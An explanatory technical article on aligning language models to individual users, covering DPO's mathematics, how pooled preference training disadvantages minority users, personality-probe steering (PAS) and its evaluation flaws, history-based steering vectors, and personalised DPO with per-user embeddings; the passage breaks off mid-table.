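# Aligning a language model with each user: personality probes, preference-conditioned DPO, and the problems of scale and outdated profiles

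## What does it mean to align a language model with one user?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its initial training on an enormous amount of writing leaves it able to continue almost any text, helpful or not. Developers therefore add a second stage, alignment training, to make the model favour responses that people approve of. Usually, annotators compare responses, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they chose. Most developers pool the judgements of all their annotators and fit one model to them. Personalised alignment instead tries to produce responses that suit the individual user.

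*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference formally. Ordinary alignment assumes a reward $r(x, y)$, which measures how good response $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. Personalised alignment assumes a reward $r(x, y, u)$ that also depends on the user $u$, and looks for the model that scores best on each user's own reward. The system can use one set of weights for everyone, rather than a separate model for each user, if it supplies $u$ in some other way.

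### From preference pairs to DPO

The basic unit of data is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. To turn such choices into rewards, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from their match results:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

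The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for straying from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the second step has an exact solution:

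$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the best possible model gives to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The number $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the two together, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible response. But solve the equation for $r$, put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, and $Z(x)$ cancels, because it is the same for both responses. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

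$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(x,y_w)}{\rho(x,y_l)}\right)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $y_w$ is the preferred response (the winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The ratio $\rho(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of response $y$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$.

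The loss is lower the more the model favors the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the implied probability of the person's choice rises to two thirds and the loss falls to 0.41. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly change the weights most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could badly degrade the model's output.

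The formula contains a prompt and two responses. It has no symbol for the person who chose between them.

### What pooling does to the minority

Take ten users who see the same prompt and the same two answers, one long and one short. Seven prefer the long answer and three the short one. Write $s$ for the reward of the long answer minus that of the short one. The pooled loss is then

$$-7\log\sigma(s) - 3\log\sigma(-s)$$

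and it is smallest where $\sigma(s) = 0.7$, which means $s = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. The fitted reward model gives every user a 70% chance of preferring the long answer. If each of the ten holds a firm view, that describes none of them. It is off by 30 points for the seven and by 70 points for the three.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that a reward model fitted without user identity reproduces the share of votes each response received, for every pair in its training data. They prove the same for the reward implicit in DPO. They also show that the smaller group is always further than the majority from the fitted preference, and that its distance grows with the size of the majority.

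They call this majority voting, though a 70% share does not by itself shut out the minority. In the exact solution above, training multiplies the odds of a long answer over a short one by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. If both were equally likely under the reference model, the trained model with $\beta = 0.5$ gives the long answer 84% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the three users who prefer short answers will almost never see one.

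Li and colleagues tested nearly the same case in an experiment. From a public collection of summaries of Reddit posts, they kept the ten most active annotators and relabelled the comparisons so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Plain DPO ranked 74.8% of the majority's test pairs correctly and 25.1% of the minority's. These figures add up to almost 100%, as expected when a single ranking is used for two groups with opposite preferences. A variant that also takes a learned vector for each user reached 89% for the majority and 94% for the minority.

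Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes annotators who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with caveats, and expects the trained model to favour directness. That holds when there are only two kinds of answer, but with more, the majority's favourite may not rank first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that, with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, pooled fitting ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the others.

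The dataset might also include a third option, an answer with a single caveat. Six people rank the direct answer first, the single caveat second and many caveats third. The other four rank the single caveat first, many caveats second and the direct answer third. The direct answer gets 60% of the votes against each rival. The single caveat gets 40% against the direct answer and 100% against many caveats, an average of 70%, so it ranks first even though six in ten people prefer the direct answer. The model's ranking therefore depends partly on which other responses happened to be in the dataset.

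Siththaranjan and colleagues call the annotator's identity "hidden context", meaning information that shapes the feedback but never reaches the model. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they need. Preference pairs don't capture this difference in stakes because they record only which response was preferred.

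Pooling is still reasonable where people largely agree, and Li and colleagues give factuality and safety as examples. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes variants that protect minorities without personalisation by minimising the loss of the worst-served group. These variants distribute dissatisfaction more fairly, but they still produce a single model, which cannot give seven people long answers and three people short ones if it has no information about its user.

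### Where information about the user can enter

A user profile is any stored description of a user, whether a paragraph of text, a list of attributes or a set of learned numbers. In *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) list the usual ingredients: personal attributes and relationships, past conversations with the model, things the user has written, and ratings or other recorded choices. A system can use this material at five points.

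| Entry point | What training adjusts | What the system keeps for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing for the individual; sometimes a shared model that summarises or follows profiles | Text |
| User embedding | The user's own numbers, often along with shared weights | One or more vectors |
| Activations | A probe or a steering vector; the model's weights stay fixed | The vector, and where to add it |
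| Adapter | Small extra weights beside a frozen model | An adapter, or a record of which shared adapters to use |
| Separate model | A reward model that scores responses for a given user | That model, or the user's input to it |

The simplest method is to change the prompt. The system adds a note such as "this user prefers short answers" above the question, or retrieves relevant past messages and pastes them in. This works even with a commercial model whose internals only the company can access. However, the added text takes up space in the prompt, and a summary leaves out some information about the user.

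A user embedding does a similar job with vectors instead of words. The model turns each token of a prompt into a vector before processing it, and the system places the user embedding, which is one or more extra vectors, in front of these. Training finds the values for the extra vectors that best explain the user's choices. The embedding can capture preferences that the user never put into words, but people can't read it.

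Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it predicts the next token. A probe is a small linear classifier trained on those numbers, for instance to separate cases where the model agrees with a statement from cases where it disagrees. The probe gives a direction, and steering means adding a vector along that direction to the activations while the model runs. The method in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) works this way and needs to store only about 1,000 numbers per person.

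An adapter changes the model's computation. In LoRA, the common form, the original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen and training fits two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product $BA$ the model adds to $W$. Liu, Qiu and colleagues distinguish systems in which all users share one adapter from systems that train one for each user, such as OPPU.

The last option leaves the language model unchanged and personalises a second model that scores candidate responses or influences the choice of tokens. The personal part can also be plain text here. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that turns a user's past choices into a prompt for the reward model, without fine-tuning. The method beat other personalised reward models by up to 4.93% on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

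*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether it matters where the same information about a user enters the system. The researchers took 152 people's questionnaire scores on 19 values, such as achievement and tradition, and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model advise on dilemmas. For each dilemma, the system picked the two relevant values that the person ranked highest. A second language model then rated which values the advice expressed, and the researchers correlated the resulting ranking with the person's own.

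The correlation was 0.13 without personalisation, 0.29 with the full profile in the prompt, and 0.37 with only the values relevant to the dilemma. Steering alone reached 0.34 and adapters trained with DPO reached 0.38, both close to the result for the shorter prompt. Adding the prompt raised the correlation to 0.48 for steering and 0.52 for adapters. Each adapter was trained for a value, so 19 adapters were enough for all users. The best combination also lowered the rated logic of the advice from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5, although the drop was smaller when human readers did the rating. Human readers also noticed less of the benefit. In a check of the prompt-only method, they rated the targeted values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale.

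### Sparse data, simulated users and win rates

Cold start is the situation in which the system knows little or nothing about a user. It affects every method, but some more than others. One sentence is enough to begin a text profile, while an embedding or an adapter needs examples of that person's choices. Xie and colleagues note that a single user's interactions are often too few for meaningful learning.

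Real feedback is scarce for researchers too, so many use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person with a given profile. These can produce training data or test a finished system. In a check of the simulator in *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, 96.6% of the replies stuck to the profile or the hidden task details and answered exactly what the agent had asked. This is good evidence that the simulator follows its instructions, but the check doesn't measure how much vaguer and less consistent real people are.

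The most common score is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. The judge is often a language model that has read the user's profile. The meaning of a win rate depends on how ties are counted and on what the judge knows. In their test on real users' conversations, Li and colleagues count a tie as a win for both sides, so two identical systems could each score 100%, and 50% is not the break-even point. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that the apparent value of personalisation depends strongly on whether the evaluator knows the user. Swapping the true profile for a scrambled one removed 57% of the difference, which suggests that much of the rest would appear even with the wrong person's profile.

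### Suiting a person and imitating a person

"Aligned with the user" can mean that a model gives responses the user likes or that it responds as the user would. Xie and colleagues treat these as separate research programmes, and Liu, Qiu and colleagues likewise distinguish role-play from serving a user's needs.

A method can aim to satisfy a user's preferences but test how well the model imitates the user. Zhu and colleagues promise responses that match an individual's preferences, but their definition of alignment includes "mirroring their behavior, thinking, and decision-making", and their test measures only imitation. The model fills in a personality questionnaire, and its score is the average distance between its answers and the person's own. If a user reports worrying a great deal, a model must report the same to get a perfect score, even though that user may well prefer a calm assistant.

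The evidence that people prefer a model with a personality like their own is mixed. *Vibe Check* (2025) reviews studies in which users responded better to agents that resembled them, but also one in which they favoured a character with a complementary personality, and a test of a health assistant that found no significant benefit from matching. In the experiment reported in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants found models that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent and satisfying, and matching opinions had a much stronger effect than matching personality.

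Sometimes the two aims coincide. Someone who asks for a draft email in their own voice wants the model to imitate them, and Xie and colleagues point out that in product recommendation, a good prediction of what people do is also a good guide to what they like. In other cases, it helps to ask what the evaluation compares the model's response with. A preference pair records which response the user preferred, so DPO on one person's pairs trains the model toward that person's tastes, whereas a questionnaire records how the user describes themselves, so fitting a model to it trains the model to resemble them. The opinion experiment shows a weakness of preference pairs: a user may prefer a response because it agrees with them or because it helped, and the pair doesn't record which.

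## How do personality probes steer a model towards one person?

Zhu and colleagues posted their method, Personality Activation Search (PAS), in August 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Earlier steering research had mostly pushed models towards one general quality, such as truthfulness or safety, for all users. PAS steers a model towards the personality of one person.

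The input is a free personality questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO-120. It has 120 short statements, such as "Make friends easily" and "Worry about things", and people take 10 to 20 minutes to rate on a five-point scale how accurately each one describes them. Each statement measures one of the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry, anger and low mood).

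### From 120 answers to a steering vector

PAS works on attention heads, the parts of a language model that collect information from earlier tokens. Each head outputs a short vector for every token. The main experiments use Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads. This gives 1,024 heads to choose from, and each outputs 128 numbers per token.

The system first turns every statement into two short texts. Both present the statement as a description of the model, followed by the question "Do you agree?" One ends with the answer "Yes" and the other with "No". The system runs both through the model, records the output of every head, and fits a probe to each head on 60% of the recordings:

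$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the head's output and $\theta$ holds the probe's weights, one for each number in $z$. The product $\theta \cdot z$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in the Bradley-Terry model. $p$ is the probability that a recording is a positive example.

The labels presumably depend on the person's own answers, with "Yes" as the positive example for a statement they called accurate and "No" for one they called inaccurate. The probe then separates answers this person would give from answers they wouldn't. Read literally, the published description makes every "Yes" positive and every "No" negative, but that would give all users the same probe, because they all rate the same 120 statements.

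The system checks each probe on the other 40% of the recordings and keeps only the heads whose probes were most accurate. Zhu and colleagues got their best result with 24 heads. Using six worked nearly as well, and using 48 worked less well, probably because the extra heads carry little information about personality.

When the model runs, PAS adds a vector to the output of each selected head:

$$a_{l+1} = a_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\left(z_l^h + \alpha\, v_l^h\right)$$

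The vector $a_l$ is the input to layer $l$, $z_l^h$ is the normal output of head $h$ in that layer, and the matrix $Q_l^h$ converts the head's short output back to the model's full width. The steering vector $v_l^h$ points in the direction of the probe's weights and is zero for heads that the system didn't select, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The formula leaves out the other half of each layer, a feed-forward network that PAS doesn't change. With 128 numbers for each of 24 heads, the system stores about 3,000 numbers per person, which is still very little but more than the 1,000 that Zhu and colleagues state.

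The last step is to find the steering strength, $\alpha$. The system tries values between 0 and 10, compares the steered model's questionnaire answers with the person's, and keeps narrowing the range around the best value. This works if the error falls to a single low point and then rises again. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's computations tend to overflow when $\alpha$ is above 10. None of these steps changes the model's weights, so PAS avoids the computationally intensive part of ordinary training, working backwards through the network to adjust them.

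### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a head outputs two numbers instead of 128, and fitting the probe gives $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$. This vector has length 1, so it can also serve as the steering vector. On one prompt, the head outputs $z = (1, -2)$. Then $\theta \cdot z = 0.6 - 1.6 = -1$, and the probe predicts a 27% chance that the model will answer as this person would.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Head output after steering | $\theta \cdot z$ | Probe's probability |
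|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −2) | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | (2.2, −0.4) | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | (3.4, 1.2) | 3 | 95% |

Steering changes the head's output only along the probe's direction. The output's component along the perpendicular direction, $(0.8, -0.6)$, is 2 in every row, so steering leaves whatever else the head encodes unchanged.

The 95% is the probe's estimate, not the chance that the model will give the person's answer. Later layers process the altered output and may amplify or cancel the change. PAS therefore chooses $\alpha$ based on the model's answers.

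PAS also adds the same vector for every question, so it can't store the fact that someone loves large parties but dislikes poetry. It can only work if the heads already represent something general, such as whether an answer would suit an outgoing person.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the effect of $\alpha$ with a conscientious, introverted user who is nervous about a job interview. The unsteered model gives a few lines of standard advice, including practising with a friend. At $\alpha = 4$, the best value for this user, it gives a nine-step plan that includes rehearsing alone first. At $\alpha = 7$, the plan has twelve steps, including a spreadsheet of likely questions and a trial run of the journey. Zhu and colleagues consider this plan too much for most people.

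### How close the answers came

To test PAS, Zhu and colleagues assembled PAPI (Personality Alignment with Personality Inventories), a dataset of questionnaire answers from 307,313 volunteers. The volunteers' average age was 25, and about 69% were from the United States. The researchers grouped them into 300 clusters with similar answers and took the person nearest the centre of each cluster as a test subject. Each method used the subject's answers to the 120-item questionnaire to predict their answers to a 300-item one.

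If the person chose 5 on an item and the model chose 3, the error is 2. Zhu and colleagues average the errors within each trait and add the five averages to get a composite. Dividing the composite by five gives the average error per item, which can range from 0 to 4.

| Method | Model | Composite error | Average error per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | Llama-3-8B | 4.41 | 0.88 |
| Full fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | 4.89 | 0.98 |
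| LoRA adapter | Llama-3-8B | 4.94 | 0.99 |
| Answers placed in the prompt ("few-shot") | Llama-3-8B | 5.96 | 1.19 |
| Prose description placed in the prompt | Llama-3-8B | 7.03 | 1.41 |
| DPO | Llama-3-8B | 7.45 | 1.49 |
| PPO | Llama-3-8B | 7.62 | 1.52 |
| PAS | Llama-3-70B | 4.74 | 0.95 |
| Answers placed in the prompt | Llama-3-70B | 5.21 | 1.04 |
| Answers placed in the prompt | GPT-4o | 4.42 | 0.88 |

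PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in classic RLHF. The prose description was a short character sketch that a language model wrote from the 120 answers.

PAS misses by a little under one step on the scale. If a person's answers were spread evenly over the five options, a model that always chose the middle option would miss by 1.2 on average, and one that answered at random would miss by 1.6. Real answers are rarely that even, but the comparison suggests that prompting Llama-3-8B worked about as well as always choosing the middle option, and that DPO and PPO were close to random guessing.

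Prompting works better on stronger models, with its composite error falling from 5.96 on the small Llama to 5.21 on the large one and 4.42 on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. PAS does slightly worse on the large Llama than on the small one, so its lead over prompting shrinks from 1.55 points to 0.47. Two sizes of one model family are weak evidence of a trend, but they give little reason to expect PAS to have a large advantage on today's much stronger models. Outside developers also can't apply PAS to a commercial model such as GPT-4o.

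Zhu and colleagues write that PAS on Llama-3-8B beats GPT-4o, but its lead on the Big Five is only 0.01. The ICLR version adds a second questionnaire on three darker traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). On these, GPT-4o with the answers in its prompt has an error of 0.80 per item, compared with 1.49 for PAS on Llama-3-8B. Across all eight traits, GPT-4o does clearly better, with a combined error of 6.81 against 8.89. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because GPT-4o refused to answer about 20% of the questions and the researchers left those out.

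The errors are also larger than in the main result when broken down by age, gender and country. Across the five traits, PAS has an average error per item of 1.27 for men and 1.43 for women, compared with 1.70 and 1.98 for prompting. One possible reason is that the main result was tested on people at the centre of a cluster, who are more typical than most and so easier to predict.

Speed was the other argument for PAS, and Zhu and colleagues give several figures for it. In the abstract, PAS needs a fifth of DPO's optimisation time. In the introduction it needs a sixth of the time of both DPO and PPO, and in the results a sixth of PPO's. In an appendix chart, for 120 examples and a batch size of 8, DPO takes 3.8 times as long as PAS and PPO 4.9 times as long, so PAS takes about a quarter of DPO's time and a fifth of PPO's. PAS is faster than training in every comparison, but putting the answers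 in the prompt needs no optimisation.

### The test contains the training questions

The longer questionnaire includes the shorter one, so predicting a person's answers to one from their answers to the other is a weaker test of generalisation than it sounds. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, built the 120-item version by keeping four of the 300-item version's ten statements for each of 30 narrower traits.

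The PAPI volunteers seem to have filled in only one questionnaire, the 300-item form. Johnson describes an online sample of 307,313 people, 185,149 of them women and 122,164 men, and PAPI has the same three numbers. Those people completed the 300-item form, and Johnson scored the short form from the same answers. PAPI's 120 training answers therefore appear to be among its 300 test answers. Zhu and colleagues state that they removed these 120 items from a separate writing test, but they don't report removing them from the questionnaire test.

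If the 120 items stayed in the test, the methods already had the answers to 40% of the questions. In the worst case, a method that copied those answers perfectly and had an average error of 0.88 overall would have an average error of 1.47 on the 180 new items. PAS is unlikely to be that bad, since a fixed vector can't memorise individual answers. Prompting can copy answers from the prompt, and fine-tuning can memorise them, so the overlap probably helped these methods more than PAS, and the ranking may well be the same without it. Still, 0.88 is not a reliable estimate of the error on unseen statements.

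The questionnaire on darker traits has a cleaner design, with 18 items for training and nine others for testing. PAS still did better than prompting on Llama-3-8B, with an average error of 1.49 per item against 1.73, but neither method predicted the answers well.

The search for $\alpha$ raises a similar problem. It picks the strength with the lowest error, but the published description doesn't specify whether that error is measured on the training answers or the test answers. If it is measured on the test answers, PAS is tuned on the same data used to evaluate it.

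### Why DPO did so badly

DPO trains on preference pairs, which a questionnaire doesn't contain. Zhu and colleagues made them by pairing each of the person's answers with its opposite, so that "very accurate" was preferred to "very inaccurate". They dropped neutral answers, which have no opposite, so each person supplied at most 120 pairs. The pairs didn't train the model to distinguish "very accurate" from "moderately accurate" or to answer "neither", although the test scores those differences.

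Training ran for 250 steps of 16 pairs each, or at least 33 passes over the same small set, so overfitting is likely.

PAS had the same 120 answers, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the gap. DPO's lack of graded feedback doesn't fully explain it either, because PPO's reward depended on how far each answer was from the person's, and PPO did no better. Full fine-tuning and LoRA, which change the model's weights as DPO and PPO do, came within about half a point of PAS on the composite, so training on one person's 120 answers can work reasonably well. The poor results seem to come from how DPO and PPO were set up here, and they are weak evidence about how DPO would do with real comparisons between responses.

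### Is a model that answers like its user more useful?

Zhu and colleagues tested this with three raters, two computer-science students and a university counsellor with a doctorate in psychology. Each rater filled in the questionnaire, and the researchers steered Llama-3-70B towards their answers. The raters then compared the steered and unmodified models' responses to 300 everyday prompts, without knowing which was which. The steered model won 38% of the comparisons, tied 31% and lost 31%.

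A seven-point lead is small. If the percentages come from 300 judgements, they amount to 114 wins and 93 losses, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. If each rater judged all 300 prompts, chance is a less likely explanation, but the result still concerns only three people.

As a control, the researchers also steered the model towards the opposite of each rater's answers. This version won 29% and lost 38%, so the direction of steering seems to matter to users, though not very much.

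The same raters favored PAS by larger margins when they judged imitation than when they judged helpfulness. In the separate writing test, the model described how it would act in situations related to the questionnaire's statements, and the raters judged how well this matched a given person's answers. They preferred PAS in 41% of cases and prompting in 21%, with the rest tied. When comparing PAS with DPO, they preferred PAS in 75% of cases and DPO in 7%. Part of the difference between the two tests must come from the choice of baseline, since the helpfulness test compared PAS with the unmodified model rather than DPO.

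A model steered to resemble a user can also take on their weaknesses. When Zhu and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B towards high conscientiousness, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 73.5% to 74.2%, and with low conscientiousness it fell to 72.8%. Each change is about nine problems out of 1,319, which could easily be noise, but scores on all eight reasoning tests moved in the same direction.

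*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports the same pattern for several traits. The researchers predicted from human psychology whether models steered high or low on each trait would do better on a benchmark, and the results matched 14 of the 19 predictions. Models steered towards high openness, which includes an interest in abstract ideas, beat those steered towards low openness on seven of eight benchmarks. Steering a model to match a user's low openness could therefore make it less capable.

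The questionnaire is also limited because it records how people see themselves. In one of Johnson's samples, acquaintances rated 160 respondents on the same five traits, and their ratings correlated with the short-form scores at only 0.37 on average. Johnson considers the short form's narrower scales good enough for research, but probably not for important decisions about individuals.

### Does personality predict what people prefer?

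A personality profile could still be useful without imitation if it helped a model guess what a user would like. To study this, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?*, built PACIFIC, a dataset of 1,200 preference statements on 20 topics such as travel, films and personal finance. Each statement has a four-option question about what to recommend and a label for the trait behind the preference, such as high openness or low extraversion.

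For four of the traits, the labels assume that people like things that resemble them, so an open person wants novelty. The researchers reversed this assumption for neuroticism, so an anxious person is assumed to want safety and to prefer a three-hour layover to a tight 45-minute one. PAS doesn't make this exception for neuroticism.

Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that choosing preferences to fit the user's inferred personality gave 76% accuracy, compared with 29.25% for choosing them at random. Guessing answers at random would score 25%. The detailed results show how much of this gain depends on information a real system wouldn't have. All the results come from one small model, Gemma-3-4B.

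| What the model received with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No preferences | 25.75% |
| Five preferences with mixed traits | 29.25% |
| Five preferences that an off-the-shelf search tool retrieved | 30.25% |
| Five preferences that a search tool trained on the dataset retrieved | 43% |
| Five preferences that match the question's trait | 63% |
| The same five, with a reminder to consider personality | 67% |
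| The same five, with the correct trait label on each | 76% |

Matching preferences by trait raises accuracy from 29.25% to 63%, and attaching the correct trait labels adds the remaining 13 points. In both cases the traits came from the dataset's annotations, so no system had inferred anyone's personality. When Gemma named the trait behind a preference itself, it was right 54.5% of the time. When a search tool selected suitable preferences without labels, accuracy reached 43% at best.

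PACIFIC includes a question only if the correct option clearly expresses the same trait as the preference and the wrong options don't, so personality predicts the answer because of how the questions were selected. The labels also describe statements, not people with measured personalities. PACIFIC therefore shows that a model can use trait information when it matters, and that irrelevant preferences distract it slightly, since adding two from other traits lowered accuracy from 63% to 61.75%. It leaves open how often a real person's Big Five scores would predict which response they prefer.

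### Steering with a user's history instead of a questionnaire

Researchers have continued to work on personality steering since PAS, though not always with real users. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used descriptions of 406 fictional characters to look for Big Five directions in a model's activations. Other researchers have dropped the questionnaire and build steering vectors from what a user has written or asked for, so they don't need to infer preferences from personality.

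The basic method runs the model twice on the same text, once with helpful context about the user and once with misleading context, and subtracts the second run's activations from the first's. *Fints* (2025) takes the helpful context from the user's own history and the misleading context from other people's. The difference should be specific to this user.

A raw history also contains much that is unrelated to the user's preferences, such as facts about the topics they asked about. *SteerX* (2025) picks out the parts that reflect preferences, rewrites them as a short description of the user's style, and calculates the steering vector from that description.

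Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FleetPilot*, object to the idea of one vector per user, because the same person may want different things from a short reply, a long essay and an automated task. Their system stores a separate pair of vectors for each past interaction. For a past question $q$ and its recorded response $y$, each vector is a difference of the form

$$\Delta = h(c_{\text{user}}, q, y) - h(c_{\text{other}}, q, y)$$

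where $h$ stands for the model's activations, $c_{\text{user}}$ is context relevant to the user and $c_{\text{other}}$ is irrelevant context. Since $q$ and $y$ are identical in both terms, the difference can't come from the content of the response. One vector of the pair comes from the point just after a layer's attention heads and the other from its feed-forward network.

When a new question arrives, FleetPilot finds the most similar past interactions, combines their vectors and adds the result to the model's activations at the same two points. It can use a new interaction once it has calculated that interaction's vectors, without retraining. Du and colleagues report that FleetPilot beat all the methods they compared it with on short texts, long texts and function calls, and that its advantage was largest when a user's history was short or their preferences shifted quickly.

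PAS needs 120 answers to start, while FleetPilot can start with a few interactions. But FleetPilot's vectors record how the model's activations change when the user's history is in the prompt. If the model doesn't detect a preference in that history, the vector is unlikely to contain it. Du and colleagues present steering as an addition to prompting with retrieved text.

Evidence from live conversations is scarcer. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) reports a user study in which 14 people talked to chatbots that adjusted their steering to the user's preferences. The strength of steering correlated at 0.44 with the preferences participants had reported, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between users. This was better than the result for a chatbot that relied on prompting alone. One version adjusted its steering according to the sentiment of the user's replies, and the researchers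 suspect that this signal was too crude to capture what people meant by their feedback.

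## How does DPO learn a separate vector for each user?

Personalised DPO (P-DPO), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, places a user's vector at the input and trains the model to respond to it, whereas steering adds the vector inside the network and leaves the model's weights unchanged. P-DPO learns from the choices each person made between responses, so users don't have to fill in a questionnaire or describe their taste.

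### Ten extra vectors in front of the prompt

Each training example in P-DPO is a preference pair with a user ID attached. The system looks up that user's embedding and places it before the prompt. Li and colleagues normally used ten vectors per user, each the size of the model's vector for one token, so a user's embedding takes up as much room as ten tokens. Llama-3-8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, which makes the embedding 40,960 numbers long. The system adds any text about the user after the learned vectors, as ordinary tokens.

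Training adjusts the embeddings and the model together, with the changes to the model going into one LoRA adapter that all users share. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(x,y_w,u)}{\rho(x,y_l,u)}\right) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(x,y_w,u_0)}{\rho(x,y_l,u_0)}\right)\right]$$

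Here $\rho(x,y,u) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x,u)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so each part is the ordinary DPO loss with a user added. The first part uses the embedding of the person who made the choice. The second uses the same pair with a generic user $u_0$ instead. The reference model receives no user embedding in either part.

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. At $\alpha = 0$ only the generic-user part remains, which amounts to ordinary DPO with a few extra input vectors, and at $\alpha = 1$ that part disappears. Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$.

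The earlier example, in which seven of ten users prefer the long answer and three prefer the short one, shows what the two parts learn. In DPO, a pair pulls on the model in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. Suppose the generic user has a 70% chance of preferring the long answer. Each of the seven users then pulls towards "long" with a force of 0.3, and each of the three pulls towards "short" with 0.7. Both sides add up to 2.1, so the generic user stays at 70%, as in pooled training. A personal embedding avoids this conflict to the extent that only its owner's pairs affect it.

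### A personal offset or a mixture

Li and colleagues compare two ways of building the embeddings. In the first, each user has a shared embedding plus a personal offset:

$$e_i = e_0 + o_i$$

The shared part $e_0$ is also the generic user's embedding. It can encode what most people want, such as accuracy, so the offset $o_i$ only has to encode how user $i$ differs.

In the second, each embedding is a weighted mixture of $K$ shared ones:

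$$e_i = w_{i1}v_1 + w_{i2}v_2 + \dots + w_{iK}v_K$$

The model learns the shared embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and the weights $w_{i1}, \dots, w_{iK}$ during training. Li and colleagues call this the cluster-based model, because users would fall into $K$ groups if each user's weight were all on one shared embedding. The weight can also be spread over several embeddings, so someone can be mostly like one group and partly like another.

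For 1,500 users of Llama-3-8B, personal offsets require about 61 million numbers, while a mixture with $K = 10$ needs about 410,000 shared numbers plus ten for each user. However, the mixture can represent only tastes that some blend of the ten shared embeddings can produce.

### The summaries with no words

The first experiment is the summarisation test described earlier. Li and colleagues relabelled the choices of ten annotators so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The annotators supplied an average of about 2,300 training comparisons each. The model was GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, and it received no text about the annotators.

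The table shows how often each version ranked a test pair correctly. The last column covers annotators who were not in the training set, whose data Li and colleagues also relabelled by length.

| Version | All ten annotators | The three who prefer short | New annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
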